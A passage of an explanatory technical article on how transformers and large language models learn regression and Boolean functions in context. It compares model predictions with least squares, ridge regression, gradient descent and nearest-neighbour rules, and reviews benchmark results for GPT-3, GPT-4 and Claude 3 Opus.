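# Giving language models synthetic regression and Boolean function-learning tasks

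## Function-learning tasks and how a language model is given them

In in-context learning, a model improves at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing, can do this for many tasks. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will usually continue with "dog", although the prompt doesn't mention translation.

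The example also shows why in-context learning is hard to study in ordinary language. French and English word pairs are common on the internet, so the model may have learned to translate during training and used the two pairs in the prompt only to identify the task. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by drawing a mathematical function at random, showing a model some inputs with their outputs, and asking for the output at a new input. If the function comes from a large enough set, the model cannot have memorised it.

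### Transformers trained on sampled functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, turned this idea into a standard experiment. They start from a function class, a set of functions of one form, such as all linear functions of 20 variables. To make one task, a program draws a function f from the class, draws random inputs, and computes the outputs. It then lays everything out as a sequence:

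x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in the sequence and predicts the missing f(x_query). During training, it predicts the function's value at every input in the sequence, using only the pairs that come before, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Each sequence uses a newly drawn function, so memorising any one function helps little, and the error falls when the transformer learns a general way to predict from examples. After training, the researchers keep the weights fixed and test the transformer on newly drawn functions.

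Such a transformer is a toy learner that starts from random weights and is trained only on sequences of examples from sampled functions, not on text. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) still generates its training tasks in the same way.

The main result of Garg and colleagues concerns linear functions, f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of 20 unknown weights. The natural baseline is least squares, the linear fit that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. Without noise, least squares needs only 20 examples to recover w exactly. The toy learner came close, with a squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Toy learners also matched or beat standard algorithms designed for sparse linear functions (where only a few of the inputs matter), small neural networks and decision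 trees.

Garg and colleagues noted that nobody knew how the tasks on which a model like GPT-3 succeeds relate to its training data, and they left open how far their own results extend to large language models. A year later, in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) observed that it was still "unclear how these findings relate to LLMs", although language models had been the main motivation for this line of work. A language model might have a general procedure for learning from examples, or it might pick the closest match among the tasks it saw in pretraining. An obvious way to check is to give the language model the synthetic task.

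### One task in two formats

The linear function f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ has weights 2 and −1. In a task with two examples, the input (0.50, 1.20) gives −0.20 and the input (1.10, −0.40) gives 2.60. If the query is (−0.70, 0.25), the correct answer is −1.65.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, feed such a task to a toy learner as vectors with one more entry than the input has variables. The first entry holds the output and the remaining entries hold the input, with zeros wherever there is nothing to report:

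```
[ 0.00,  0.50,  1.20]
[-0.20,  0.00,  0.00]
[ 0.00,  1.10, -0.40]
[ 2.60,  0.00,  0.00]
[ 0.00, -0.70,  0.25]
```

That is the whole input, five positions long. The toy learner returns one real number.

A language model needs text. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, who put regression tasks to 12 language models, write them like this, with inputs rounded to two decimals:

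```
Feature 1: 0.50
Feature 2: 1.20
Output: -0.20

Feature 1: 1.10
Feature 2: -0.40
Output: 2.60

Feature 1: -0.70
Feature 2: 0.25
Output:
```

They put an instruction to output only the number in front, because some models otherwise added explanations before answering.

### What changes in the text version

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. The input (0.50, 1.20) took up one position in the toy learner's sequence. In the prompt, the same input takes up two lines and more than a dozen tokens, which the language model has to combine before it can compare one input with another.

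Models differ in how they divide digits into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided much of this by using Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. Each input bit and the answer appear in the prompt as a 0 or a 1. Each input is still a string of tokens, whereas the toy learner receives a single vector.

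The model also produces its answer one token at a time. To write −1.65, a model with single-digit tokens produces the minus sign, "1", the point, "6" and "5", each in a separate pass through the network. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that how numbers are split into tokens changes the problem a model learns to solve in training. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately gets feedback on each digit, whereas one that writes 578 as a single token has to predict all three digits in one pass, and the training loss doesn't reward it for getting only two right.

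Their evidence comes from training small transformers to add three-digit numbers while varying the token formats of the inputs and answers independently. The speed and reliability of training depended mostly on the answer format. I would not rely too heavily on this result for our purposes, and they do not either.

 

The best model with digit inputs and whole-number answers reached 98.9% accuracy, against 85.3% for the best model with whole numbers on both sides, so the input format matters too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann say they cannot predict how large the effect is in full-sized models. The evidence from those models is indirect. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) traces separate pathways for separate digit positions in language models with multi-digit tokens, and a single pathway in models with single-digit tokens.

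Some of the gap between two language models on regression prompts may come from the way they write numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numeric reasoning and found that 83 compared models across the two token formats without mentioning the difference.

The training loss also differs. A toy regression learner trains on squared error, so a prediction of −1.66 adds almost nothing to the loss when the true value is −1.65. Next-token loss depends only on the probability given to the exact correct token, so probability given to a numerically close token does not reduce it.

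Language models can also write out intermediate steps, which a toy learner cannot do. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight frontier models on nine numerical tasks and found that they rely heavily on long chains of written reasoning to calculate. Telling a model to output only the number prevents visible working, but experimenters cannot always switch reasoning off. *Variable names provide priors* (2026), for example, could only choose among reasoning effort levels for GPT-5.2, and used low.

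The text prompt also does not state the function class. Infinitely many functions fit the two examples in the prompt above, and the examples determine the answer −1.65 only under the assumption that the function is linear with no constant term. A toy learner trained only on such functions has this assumption in its weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues ask the model to learn "the underlying boolean function" from the examples without naming the class, and there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven input bits.

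A larger difference in training lies behind this. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that toy learners are trained and tested on the same narrow family of tasks, always in the same format of pairs followed by a query. Language models train on natural text, and in-context learning emerges without being trained for directly. Researchers know a toy learner's task distribution and can work out the Bayes-optimal prediction, the one with the lowest expected error under that distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of tasks implicit in a language model's training text.

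That text may even contain the test functions. Vacareanu and colleagues used some well-known benchmark formulas and warned that the models could have seen other data from them, although the test points themselves were almost certainly new. They wrote five new non-linear functions to reduce this risk.

Pretraining also gives a language model a prior, meaning expectations about the function before it sees any examples. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) write in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* that it "remains unclear which functional priors these models have". In their tests, language models' answers fitted rough functions better than smooth ones. Part of this came from the scoring method, which also favoured rough functions when they applied it to a predictor built for smooth ones.

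A language model can use variable names to guess how the variables are related, which a toy learner can't do because it has no words to draw on. If the prompt called the two columns "car weight" and "fuel economy", a model could guess the direction of the relationship before reading any numbers. *Variable names provide priors* takes its title from this effect. A fairly neutral label, such as "Feature 1", makes this kind of guess harder.

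### Three claims about a correct answer

Suppose that a language model completes the prompt with −1.65, and goes on to do equally well on hundreds of similar tasks. It is tempting to conclude that it works like a toy learner. That conclusion bundles together three claims:

- **The language model can do the task.** Its predictions improve with more examples and beat crude rules such as guessing the average output.
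- **It follows the same algorithm as the toy learner.** Both use the same procedure to get from the examples to a prediction.
- **It uses the same internal computation.** The two networks carry out that procedure in the same way, through corresponding quantities and operations in their layers.

Prediction errors can show that a model does the task, but they are weaker evidence of which algorithm it uses, though they do rule out some candidates. In the example above, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the most similar input already seen, would predict −0.20, so a model that reliably predicts −1.65 is not using that rule. But solving directly for the least-squares weights gives −1.65, and so does gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts the weights in small steps until the error stops falling. Akyürek and colleagues are explicit that their main measure of agreement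 compares the outputs of two predictors "regardless of the algorithm used".

Asking the language model how it got its answer does not reliably show how it did so either. Vacareanu and colleagues found that the reasoning a model gave sometimes did not fit the number it predicted.

Even if a language model and a toy learner use the same algorithm, their mechanisms, the internal computations that produce their answers, can differ. A language model could write down two simultaneous equations in its reasoning, solve them for the weights 2 and −1, and apply them to the query. Its input-output profile, the pattern of its answers across inputs, would match least squares perfectly, but its mechanism would be very different from that of a toy learner that produces its answer in one pass.

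Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of gradient descent, or update a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to include one more example. Shen and colleagues object to treating such results as evidence about language models, because they don't show that pretraining on text produces weights that run these algorithms.

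Evidence about a network's internal computation has to come from inside the network. Akyürek and colleagues examined the later layers of their toy learners and could decode an estimate of the weights w and other quantities that a regression algorithm would need along the way. They call this evidence preliminary. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained for least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts shifted, which should not happen if a network really computes least squares. Researchers still dispute which algorithm the toy learners use, and any claim that language models share it depends on the answer.

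## What the reference algorithms predict and what a match can show

To compare a language model with a standard algorithm, a researcher needs to know what the algorithm would answer. Standard algorithms can give different answers even on a small task, such as one with two input variables where the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 and the query is (0, 1).

### Five rules and their answers

Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent all turn the examples into a list of weights w and predict w·x for a query x. Let X be the table with one example input per row, and y the list of outputs. The formulas use two summaries of these data, Xᵀy and XᵀX. Xᵀy is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output. If the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have outputs 2 and 3, Xᵀy is 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). XᵀX is a square table with each variable's sum of squares on the diagonal and the sum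 of products for each pair of variables elsewhere. For the same examples, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1).

Least squares computes the weights as:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

With two examples and two unknown weights, it can fit the data exactly. The weights are (2, 1), so the prediction at (0, 1) is 1.

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of w. This adds one term to the formula, where I is the identity matrix:

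w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With λ = 1 the weights shrink to (1.4, 0.8), and the prediction falls to 0.8.

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. From a starting guess of w = 0, that direction is Xᵀy, so one step of size η gives:

w = ηXᵀy

A step of size 0.2 gives the weights (1.0, 0.6) and a prediction of 0.6. This step size assumes the loss is half the sum of squared errors. In papers that average over the examples or leave out the half, the same step has a different size. A second step brings the prediction to 0.88, and after many steps it settles at 1, the least-squares answer.

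The other two rules don't use weights. The closest example to the query is (1, 1), so the nearest-neighbour rule predicts 3. The mean does not depend on the inputs and predicts 2.5.

### When ridge regression is the best possible prediction

Suppose a program draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each output. Ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² then gives the Bayes-optimal prediction.

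1. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the outputs that remain possible after the examples, weighted by their probability. A prediction that misses this average by c adds c² to the expected error.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights w given the examples is proportional to the prior probability of w times the probability of the observed outputs under w. For Gaussian weights and noise, this product is exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²) · exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ²).
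3. The most probable w therefore minimises ‖w‖²/2τ² + Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ². Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is what ridge regression minimises when λ = σ²/τ².
4. Because the expression is quadratic in w, the distribution over w is again Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The ridge weights are therefore also the average weights, and w·x is the average output at the query.

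In the worked example, 0.8 is the best answer if the noise and the weights have the same variance. If the noise variance is a quarter of the weight variance, the right penalty is 0.25 and the best answer is 0.97. As the noise goes to zero, the best answer approaches 1. Scoring by mean absolute error doesn't change the best answer, because the median of a Gaussian equals its mean.

Ridge regression is no longer the best predictor when these assumptions fail. If most of the weights are exactly zero, a method that looks for a few non-zero weights does better. If some weights vary more than others, each needs its own penalty, and if the noise includes occasional outliers, a method that discounts them does better. For random smooth functions, Gaussian-process prediction plays the role that ridge regression plays for linear ones. These distinctions matter for language models because nobody knows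 their prior. A model that answers 1 on noisy data may be reasoning badly, or its prior may assume less noise than the experimenter added.

### Which tests tell the rules apart

The choice of query decides whether a test can distinguish the rules at all. These are their predictions from the same two examples at three different queries:

| Rule | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
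| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3 | 2 or 3 (a tie) | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At (1, 0.5), halfway between the examples, least squares and the mean both give 2.5. On a benchmark with many queries like this, a model that only averages the example outputs could appear to be doing regression. The query (1, 0) repeats an example, so least squares and the nearest-neighbour rule give the same prediction. The query (0, 1) is the only one for which all five algorithms give different predictions.

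Even the query (0, 1) separates them only if their settings are fixed. With a penalty of about 2.29, ridge regression also predicts 0.6 there, as the gradient step does. At (1, 0) the two then predict 1.03 and 1.00, and noise in the model's answers could easily hide that gap, even after averaging. An experimenter who tunes the penalty and the step size to fit a model's answers will probably find more than one good fit.

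What a match can show depends on the kind of task as much as on the query. With fewer examples than input variables, many different weights fit the data perfectly. Given only (1, 1) → 3, the weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all work. By convention, least squares then takes the shortest weight vector, (1.5, 1.5), whereas a method that favours few non-zero weights would choose (3, 0) or (0, 3). A model's answers on such tasks show which kind of solution it tends towards when several fit the data equally well.

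On noisy data, least squares fits the noise more closely than ridge regression does, so their predictions differ, especially when there are few examples. As examples accumulate, XᵀX grows while the ridge penalty stays the same, so the two predictions gradually converge.

Unequal input scales are useful because changing an input's units changes the predictions of ridge regression and the gradient step, but not of least squares. Suppose the second variable is a length and we halve its unit. Its values double, so the examples become (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 2) → 3, and the query becomes (0, 2). Least squares still predicts 1, but ridge regression's prediction rises from 0.8 to 1.45, and the gradient step's rises from 0.6 to 2.4.

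Many noiseless examples make it hard to tell which algorithm a model matches, because least squares then predicts exactly, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent with enough steps predict almost the same values.

### How closely toy learners match

Akyürek and colleagues tested toy learners in several of these regimes, and their study is a good benchmark for how much evidence a claim about algorithms needs. They trained transformers on linear functions of eight variables, with 40 examples per sequence. The best transformer had 16 layers, and they compared its answers with those of least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent (either one step on all the examples together or one pass through them in order) and averages of the three nearest neighbours.

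They measured agreement between predictors in two ways. For the squared prediction difference, they gave two predictors the same examples and query, squared the difference between the predictions, and averaged over many random tasks. The implicit linear weight difference compares the predictors' weights. They collected each predictor's predictions at many additional queries, fitted a linear function to them, and treated the fitted weights as the ones the predictor was using. For instance, a predictor that outputs 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) has implicit weights (2, 1), and the squared distance from these to the one-step weights (1.0, 0.6) is 1.16.

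On noiseless data, with almost any number of examples, the transformer stayed within 0.01 of least squares on both measures after scaling for the number of variables. The other rules matched the transformer less closely, especially nearest neighbours. With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's answers matched those given by the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

They then added noise and varied both σ² and τ². In every setting, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer's answers was the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ². I find this their most convincing behavioural result, because theory determines the right penalty in advance and the transformer's behaviour changed with it.

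The closest algorithm also depended on the network's depth. On noiseless data, one-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers to least squares. However, Akyürek and colleagues note that the gradient step did not fit the one-layer networks well in absolute terms.

Width, the size of the network's internal vectors, had a similar effect. In Akyürek and colleagues' proof that a transformer can compute ridge regression, the width grows with the square of the number of input variables. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with a width of only 16 for eight variables and 32 for sixteen. The researchers infer that training finds a method that needs less width than the one in their proof.

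An appendix reports a discrepancy that did not show up in either agreement measure. Least-squares answers are always a linear function of the query, but the transformer's answers were not quite linear when it had few examples, and became more linear as examples accumulated. The transformer's procedure therefore can't be exactly least squares, even where the two agree closely on average.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. In tasks with four variables, probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. A small neural network recovered both better than a linear probe did, so the transformer stores them in a less direct form than the proofs assume. As a control, they probed a transformer trained on tasks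 where every weight was always 1, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered Xᵀy much less well from that transformer.

The probes support the idea that the network does some form of regression, but they are weaker evidence of which form, because one gradient step, ridge regression and least squares all use Xᵀy. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present. To find out whether later layers use it, a researcher would have to change the quantity inside the network and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

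### Gradient descent in an attention layer

The closest match between an algorithm and a trained network's weights comes from a much simpler model. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the sequence. For each position, an attention layer computes a relevance score for the other positions and adds up their contents in proportion to the scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and sum to one, while linear attention skips this step.

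In the construction, each position holds an example's input and output. The layer's weights set each example's score to the dot product of its input with the query, and its content to its output. The layer then computes η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which equals the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. In the worked example, the scores at (0, 1) are 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, so the layer produces 0.2 × (2 × 0 + 3 × 1) = 0.6.

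They next trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless tasks with ten variables and ten examples. Its predictions on 10,000 new tasks agreed almost perfectly with one gradient step of the best size. They point out that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they ran three further tests:

- **Comparing the weights.** After a simple rescaling, the trained weights looked like the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either.
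- **Changing the data.** When they made the inputs or the function's weights larger or smaller than in training, the layer and gradient descent had the same errors.
- **Repeating the layer.** Applying the trained layer up to 50 times, with each update scaled down, reduced the error just as repeated gradient steps did.

The match gets worse as the network becomes more realistic. Networks with several layers do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, they had to tune two numbers per layer, and simply averaging the weights now added error. Agreement was also worse with softmax attention. They expect their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

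One of their experiments is closer to a text prompt because it puts each input and its output in separate positions. A two-layer network trained on this format matched one step of gradient descent. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring position, and they interpret this as the layer copying each output next to its input so that the second layer can do the regression.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives a reason why training would find a gradient step. It proves that if the inputs, weights and noise are all Gaussian and the input variables are independent with equal variance, the lowest training loss that one linear attention layer can reach is that of one gradient step with a particular step size.

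Their proof starts from ridge regression, which gives the Bayes-optimal prediction for these data. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge weights. The layer can't reduce this distance to zero, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the layer can only multiply and add. But rotating all the inputs or flipping the sign of all the outputs leaves the task distribution unchanged. They use this symmetry to show that replacing the ridge weights in the loss with ηXᵀy, for the right η, changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can produce ηXᵀy exactly, so the loss is lowest when it does.

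The theorem establishes what the best layer computes, but training might fail to find that layer. Mahankali and colleagues cite concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues, who prove that an idealised form of training reaches the optimum.

The result also limits how much one step can reduce the error. Without noise, the best step size is 1/(n + d + 1) for n examples and d variables, and the remaining squared error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always answering zero. With 20 variables and 40 examples, that fraction is 0.34. The toy learner of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 in the same setting, so it must do considerably more than one plain step.

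Two extensions of the theorem affect how to interpret a match. If the input variables have unequal variances or are correlated, the best layer takes a preconditioned gradient step, which corrects for the differences in scale. If the outputs come from a non-linear function, such as a random neural network, the best layer still takes one plain gradient step for *linear* regression. A match in that case reflects the limits of the layer and is almost no evidence about the functions it trained on. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that such limits might matter for language models too, since a model that must handle many tasks may have little capacity for each.

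### Why equal answers leave the mechanism open

Two different computations can give the gradient step's answer. A system can build the weights ηXᵀy = (1.0, 0.6) and apply them to the query. It can also compare the query with each example, scale that example's output in proportion to the result, and add up the scaled outputs, as the attention layer does, without forming the weights. Both methods give 0.6 at (0, 1) and agree at every other query, so no test based on exact answers alone can tell them apart.

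In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described trained networks that answered every problem correctly using two different algorithms. They trained small one-layer networks on addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to zero after 58, as hours do on a clock. Many of these networks learned to place the numbers around circles. Some used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, adding the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. Others used the Pizza algorithm, averaging the two points and working out the sum from the direction of the midpoint.

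The Pizza and Clock algorithms differ in the scores they give to the possible answers before picking one. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to determine. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives the correct answer a lower score for such pairs, while the Clock algorithm does not. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so the formula for the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well. Networks trained on the same data learned different algorithms depending on their width and how much they relied on attention.

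Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of such circuits, treating all the neurons behind each representation as a group, and concluded that both kinds of architecture implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes Clock and Pizza networks as carrying out one abstract procedure despite low-level differences. Researchers disagree partly about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. The same problem arises when someone says that a language model and a toy learner both "do gradient descent".

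Examining a network's internals does not always establish which algorithm it uses either. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues verified one step of the Pizza algorithm only by listing the corresponding component's outputs for all possible inputs, which left open how the component produces them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed tests of whether they matched the network's internal causal structure.

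Agreement across many well-chosen queries narrows the candidate algorithms. If a model's answers are linear in the query, eight linearly independent queries can recover its implicit weights for a task with eight variables. Repeating this with few examples, added noise and unequal scales shows how those weights depend on the data. These tests would quickly rule out the mean and the nearest-neighbour rule, as well as any gradient step or ridge penalty that fits only one setting.

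The remaining procedures give the same or nearly the same answers. Their errors can sometimes distinguish them, because gradient descent that stops early produces a different pattern of errors from matrix inversion with rounding errors. The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers may also help, as the scores did for Clock and Pizza. Changing the input in a way that should not affect an algorithm's answer can rule out that algorithm directly. All five rules ignore the order of the examples, apart from ties between neighbours, so a model whose prediction changes when the examples are reordered is not following any of the five exactly.

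## Linear and non-linear regression from examples in the prompt

The simplest way to compare a language model with the reference algorithms is to give them all the same examples and see which predictions come closest to the true values. A 2022 forum post did this with OpenAI's GPT-3. Vacareanu and colleagues cite the post as an earlier effort similar to their own, much larger benchmark.

### Early tests on GPT-3

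Most of the GPT-3 tests were classification tasks. One used the Iris dataset, which lists four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Copies of Iris are all over the internet, so the experimenter changed the numbers by multiplying every measurement by 14, adding 6 and rounding the result. The prompt listed 75 flowers with their species, and GPT-3 had to give the species of a new flower.

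The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 95.73% of the time. A vote among the five nearest neighbours had the same accuracy, and logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached 96.26%. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. Given the first rows of the transformed dataset, GPT-3 produced more than 200 further rows, and none of those checked matched the real ones.

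Iris is an easy dataset on which very different rules do equally well. The experimenter also made up nine problems with two input variables and two classes, each with a different arrangement of points, and put 50 examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 averaged 75.93% accuracy, compared with 81.78% for nearest neighbours and 62.34% for logistic regression. Logistic regression did badly because a straight line cannot separate the classes in several of the arrangements. In one of them, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, and logistic regression scored 48%, GPT-3 70% and nearest neighbours 90%. So GPT-3 was not acting as a linear classifier on these problems, and could have been doing something like a vote among neighbours, with mistakes. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did almost as well as the largest, averaging 75.68%.

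In another variation, the experimenter replaced each digit with a fixed letter. The prompt still held the same information, but average accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, or to 62% with spaces between the letters. GPT-3 was evidently using what it had learned about digits in pretraining, which a toy learner does not need.

The regression tests had a single input variable and noisy outputs. From 15 examples of y = −22x + 45, with noise of standard deviation 100, GPT-3 continued the line into a region where it had seen no examples. A nearest-neighbour rule can't do this, because it only returns outputs it has seen or averages of them. With y = 24x + 95, the predictions outside the range of the examples were reasonable but got worse with distance. GPT-3 extrapolated one quadratic function well and failed on another. The experimenter showed plots instead of error figures and did not test regression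 systematically, so the results show only that GPT-3 could sometimes extend a trend.

### Twelve models on linear functions

Vacareanu and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. In the main experiments, each model got 50 examples and predicted the output for one new input. They repeated this 100 times per function with different random data. They gave the same examples to standard regression algorithms, using the default settings of a widely used software library, and to three crude rules that predicted the mean output, the most recent output or a randomly chosen earlier output. They tuned neither the algorithms nor the prompt.

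The linear tasks had inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and no noise. Some tasks included input variables with a weight of zero. On a task with three input variables, only one of which affected the output, linear regression had a mean absolute error of 0.12 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.14. The errors of GPT-4 (2.26), gradient boosting (2.58) and random forest (5.32) were much larger. By comparison, always answering zero would give an average error of about 40.

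Linear regression would be exact on noiseless data if the inputs had not been rounded to two decimals. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, and with an average weight of 50 this moves the output by about 0.12, which accounts for all of linear regression's error. Claude 3 Opus was therefore close to the best any method could do with these prompts.

On linear tasks, Claude 3 Opus was among the top three methods whenever only one variable mattered, but it ranked lower when more did. With ten input variables, five of them relevant, it beat random forest and gradient boosting but did worse than linear regression. With three relevant variables out of ten, even random forest and gradient boosting beat it. Least squares handles such tasks easily, since 50 noiseless examples are plenty for ten weights, so Claude 3 Opus was not accurately carrying out least squares on them.

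A model could also solve the easiest tasks by finding the one relevant variable and dividing an output by its value. This shortcut would work almost perfectly on those tasks but fail when several variables matter, a pattern similar to Claude 3 Opus's results.

### Non-linear functions

The non-linear tasks include three formulas that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced as tests for regression methods. The second, known as Friedman #2, is:

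y = √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²)

Outputs are typically in the hundreds. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 6.4 and GPT-4 had one of 32.8. In the main comparison, only linear regression with the squares and products of the inputs added as variables did better than Claude 3 Opus. The formula's answer is close to x₂x₃ for most inputs, because x₂ runs into the hundreds while x₁ stays below 100. The extended linear regression includes this product as a variable. A language model that picked up on the product would also do well without the rest of the formula.

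The best results for language models came on one of the functions that Vacareanu and colleagues wrote themselves, a rising line with waves on it:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models, with Claude 3 Opus first. The function has one input, between 0 and 100, so 50 examples are about 2 apart on average. A method can therefore predict accurately from nearby points without identifying the sines and cosines that make up the function. Vacareanu and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods also do well here.

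The models did much worse on functions defined by randomly initialised neural networks. The table gives average ranks among about 50 methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Linear | Friedman | New functions | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
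| Linear regression with squares and products | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Nearest neighbours (default) | 32.7 | 27.3 | 23.6 | 11.0 |
| Mean of the outputs | 48.5 | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 |

On the random networks, plain linear regression ranked above every language model, and Llama 2 ranked below the mean. The toy learners of Garg and colleagues did well on small neural networks, but they had been trained on functions of that kind. Lines, products and waves are common in ordinary text, but nothing in it resembles the output of a random network. This fits the idea that language models do well on functions that their pretraining makes likely, though the evidence comes from only two random networks.

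### Which algorithms the errors rule out

Random forest and gradient boosting are weak baselines for a linear function. Both methods combine decision trees, and a tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, so it has to approximate a slope with steps. With only fifty examples, those steps are coarse. *Robustness is Important* (2025), a paper on the limits of data fitting with language models, sets a stricter standard by treating linear regression as the "oracle" when testing GPT-4o-mini on linear data. Random forest and nearest neighbours perform comparatively badly there too.

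The comparison with linear methods is more informative. For the task with one relevant variable out of three, the error of some candidates follows from the formulas for ridge regression and gradient descent:

- **One gradient step.** Even with the best step size, a single step from zero weights would have an average error of about 10. Both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were far more accurate than that.
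- **Ridge regression with a penalty of 1.** With 50 examples, this penalty shrinks the weights by about 2%, for an average error of about 0.8. Claude 3 Opus was more accurate than this as well.
- **Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.05.** The shrinkage is now so small that rounding hides it, and the error is practically the same as for least squares.

Gradient descent with many steps would also match least squares. The benchmark can't distinguish these methods, because its linear tasks have many more examples than unknown weights and no added noise.

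Vacareanu and colleagues also did not compare the methods' predictions query by query, as Akyürek and colleagues did with toy learners, so we only know how far each method was from the true values. Two methods that are both nearly exact must make similar predictions. But GPT-4 and gradient boosting, which had similar errors of 2.26 and 2.58, may have been wrong on different queries and in different directions.

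Vacareanu and colleagues examined one alternative in more detail, that in-context learning is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction. They ran 70 variants of nearest-neighbour prediction, with 1 to 11 neighbours and different ways of measuring distance and weighting the neighbours. The nine best methods were language models on every dataset in this comparison except Friedman #1, where Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet still beat all 70 variants.

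This is good evidence against simple copying or averaging on those functions. It does not rule out other local methods, because all 70 variants average the outputs of nearby examples, and a method that fits a line through the nearby points would beat them on any smooth function. On the random networks, however, some nearest-neighbour variants did better than Claude 3 Opus.

### How quickly the errors fall

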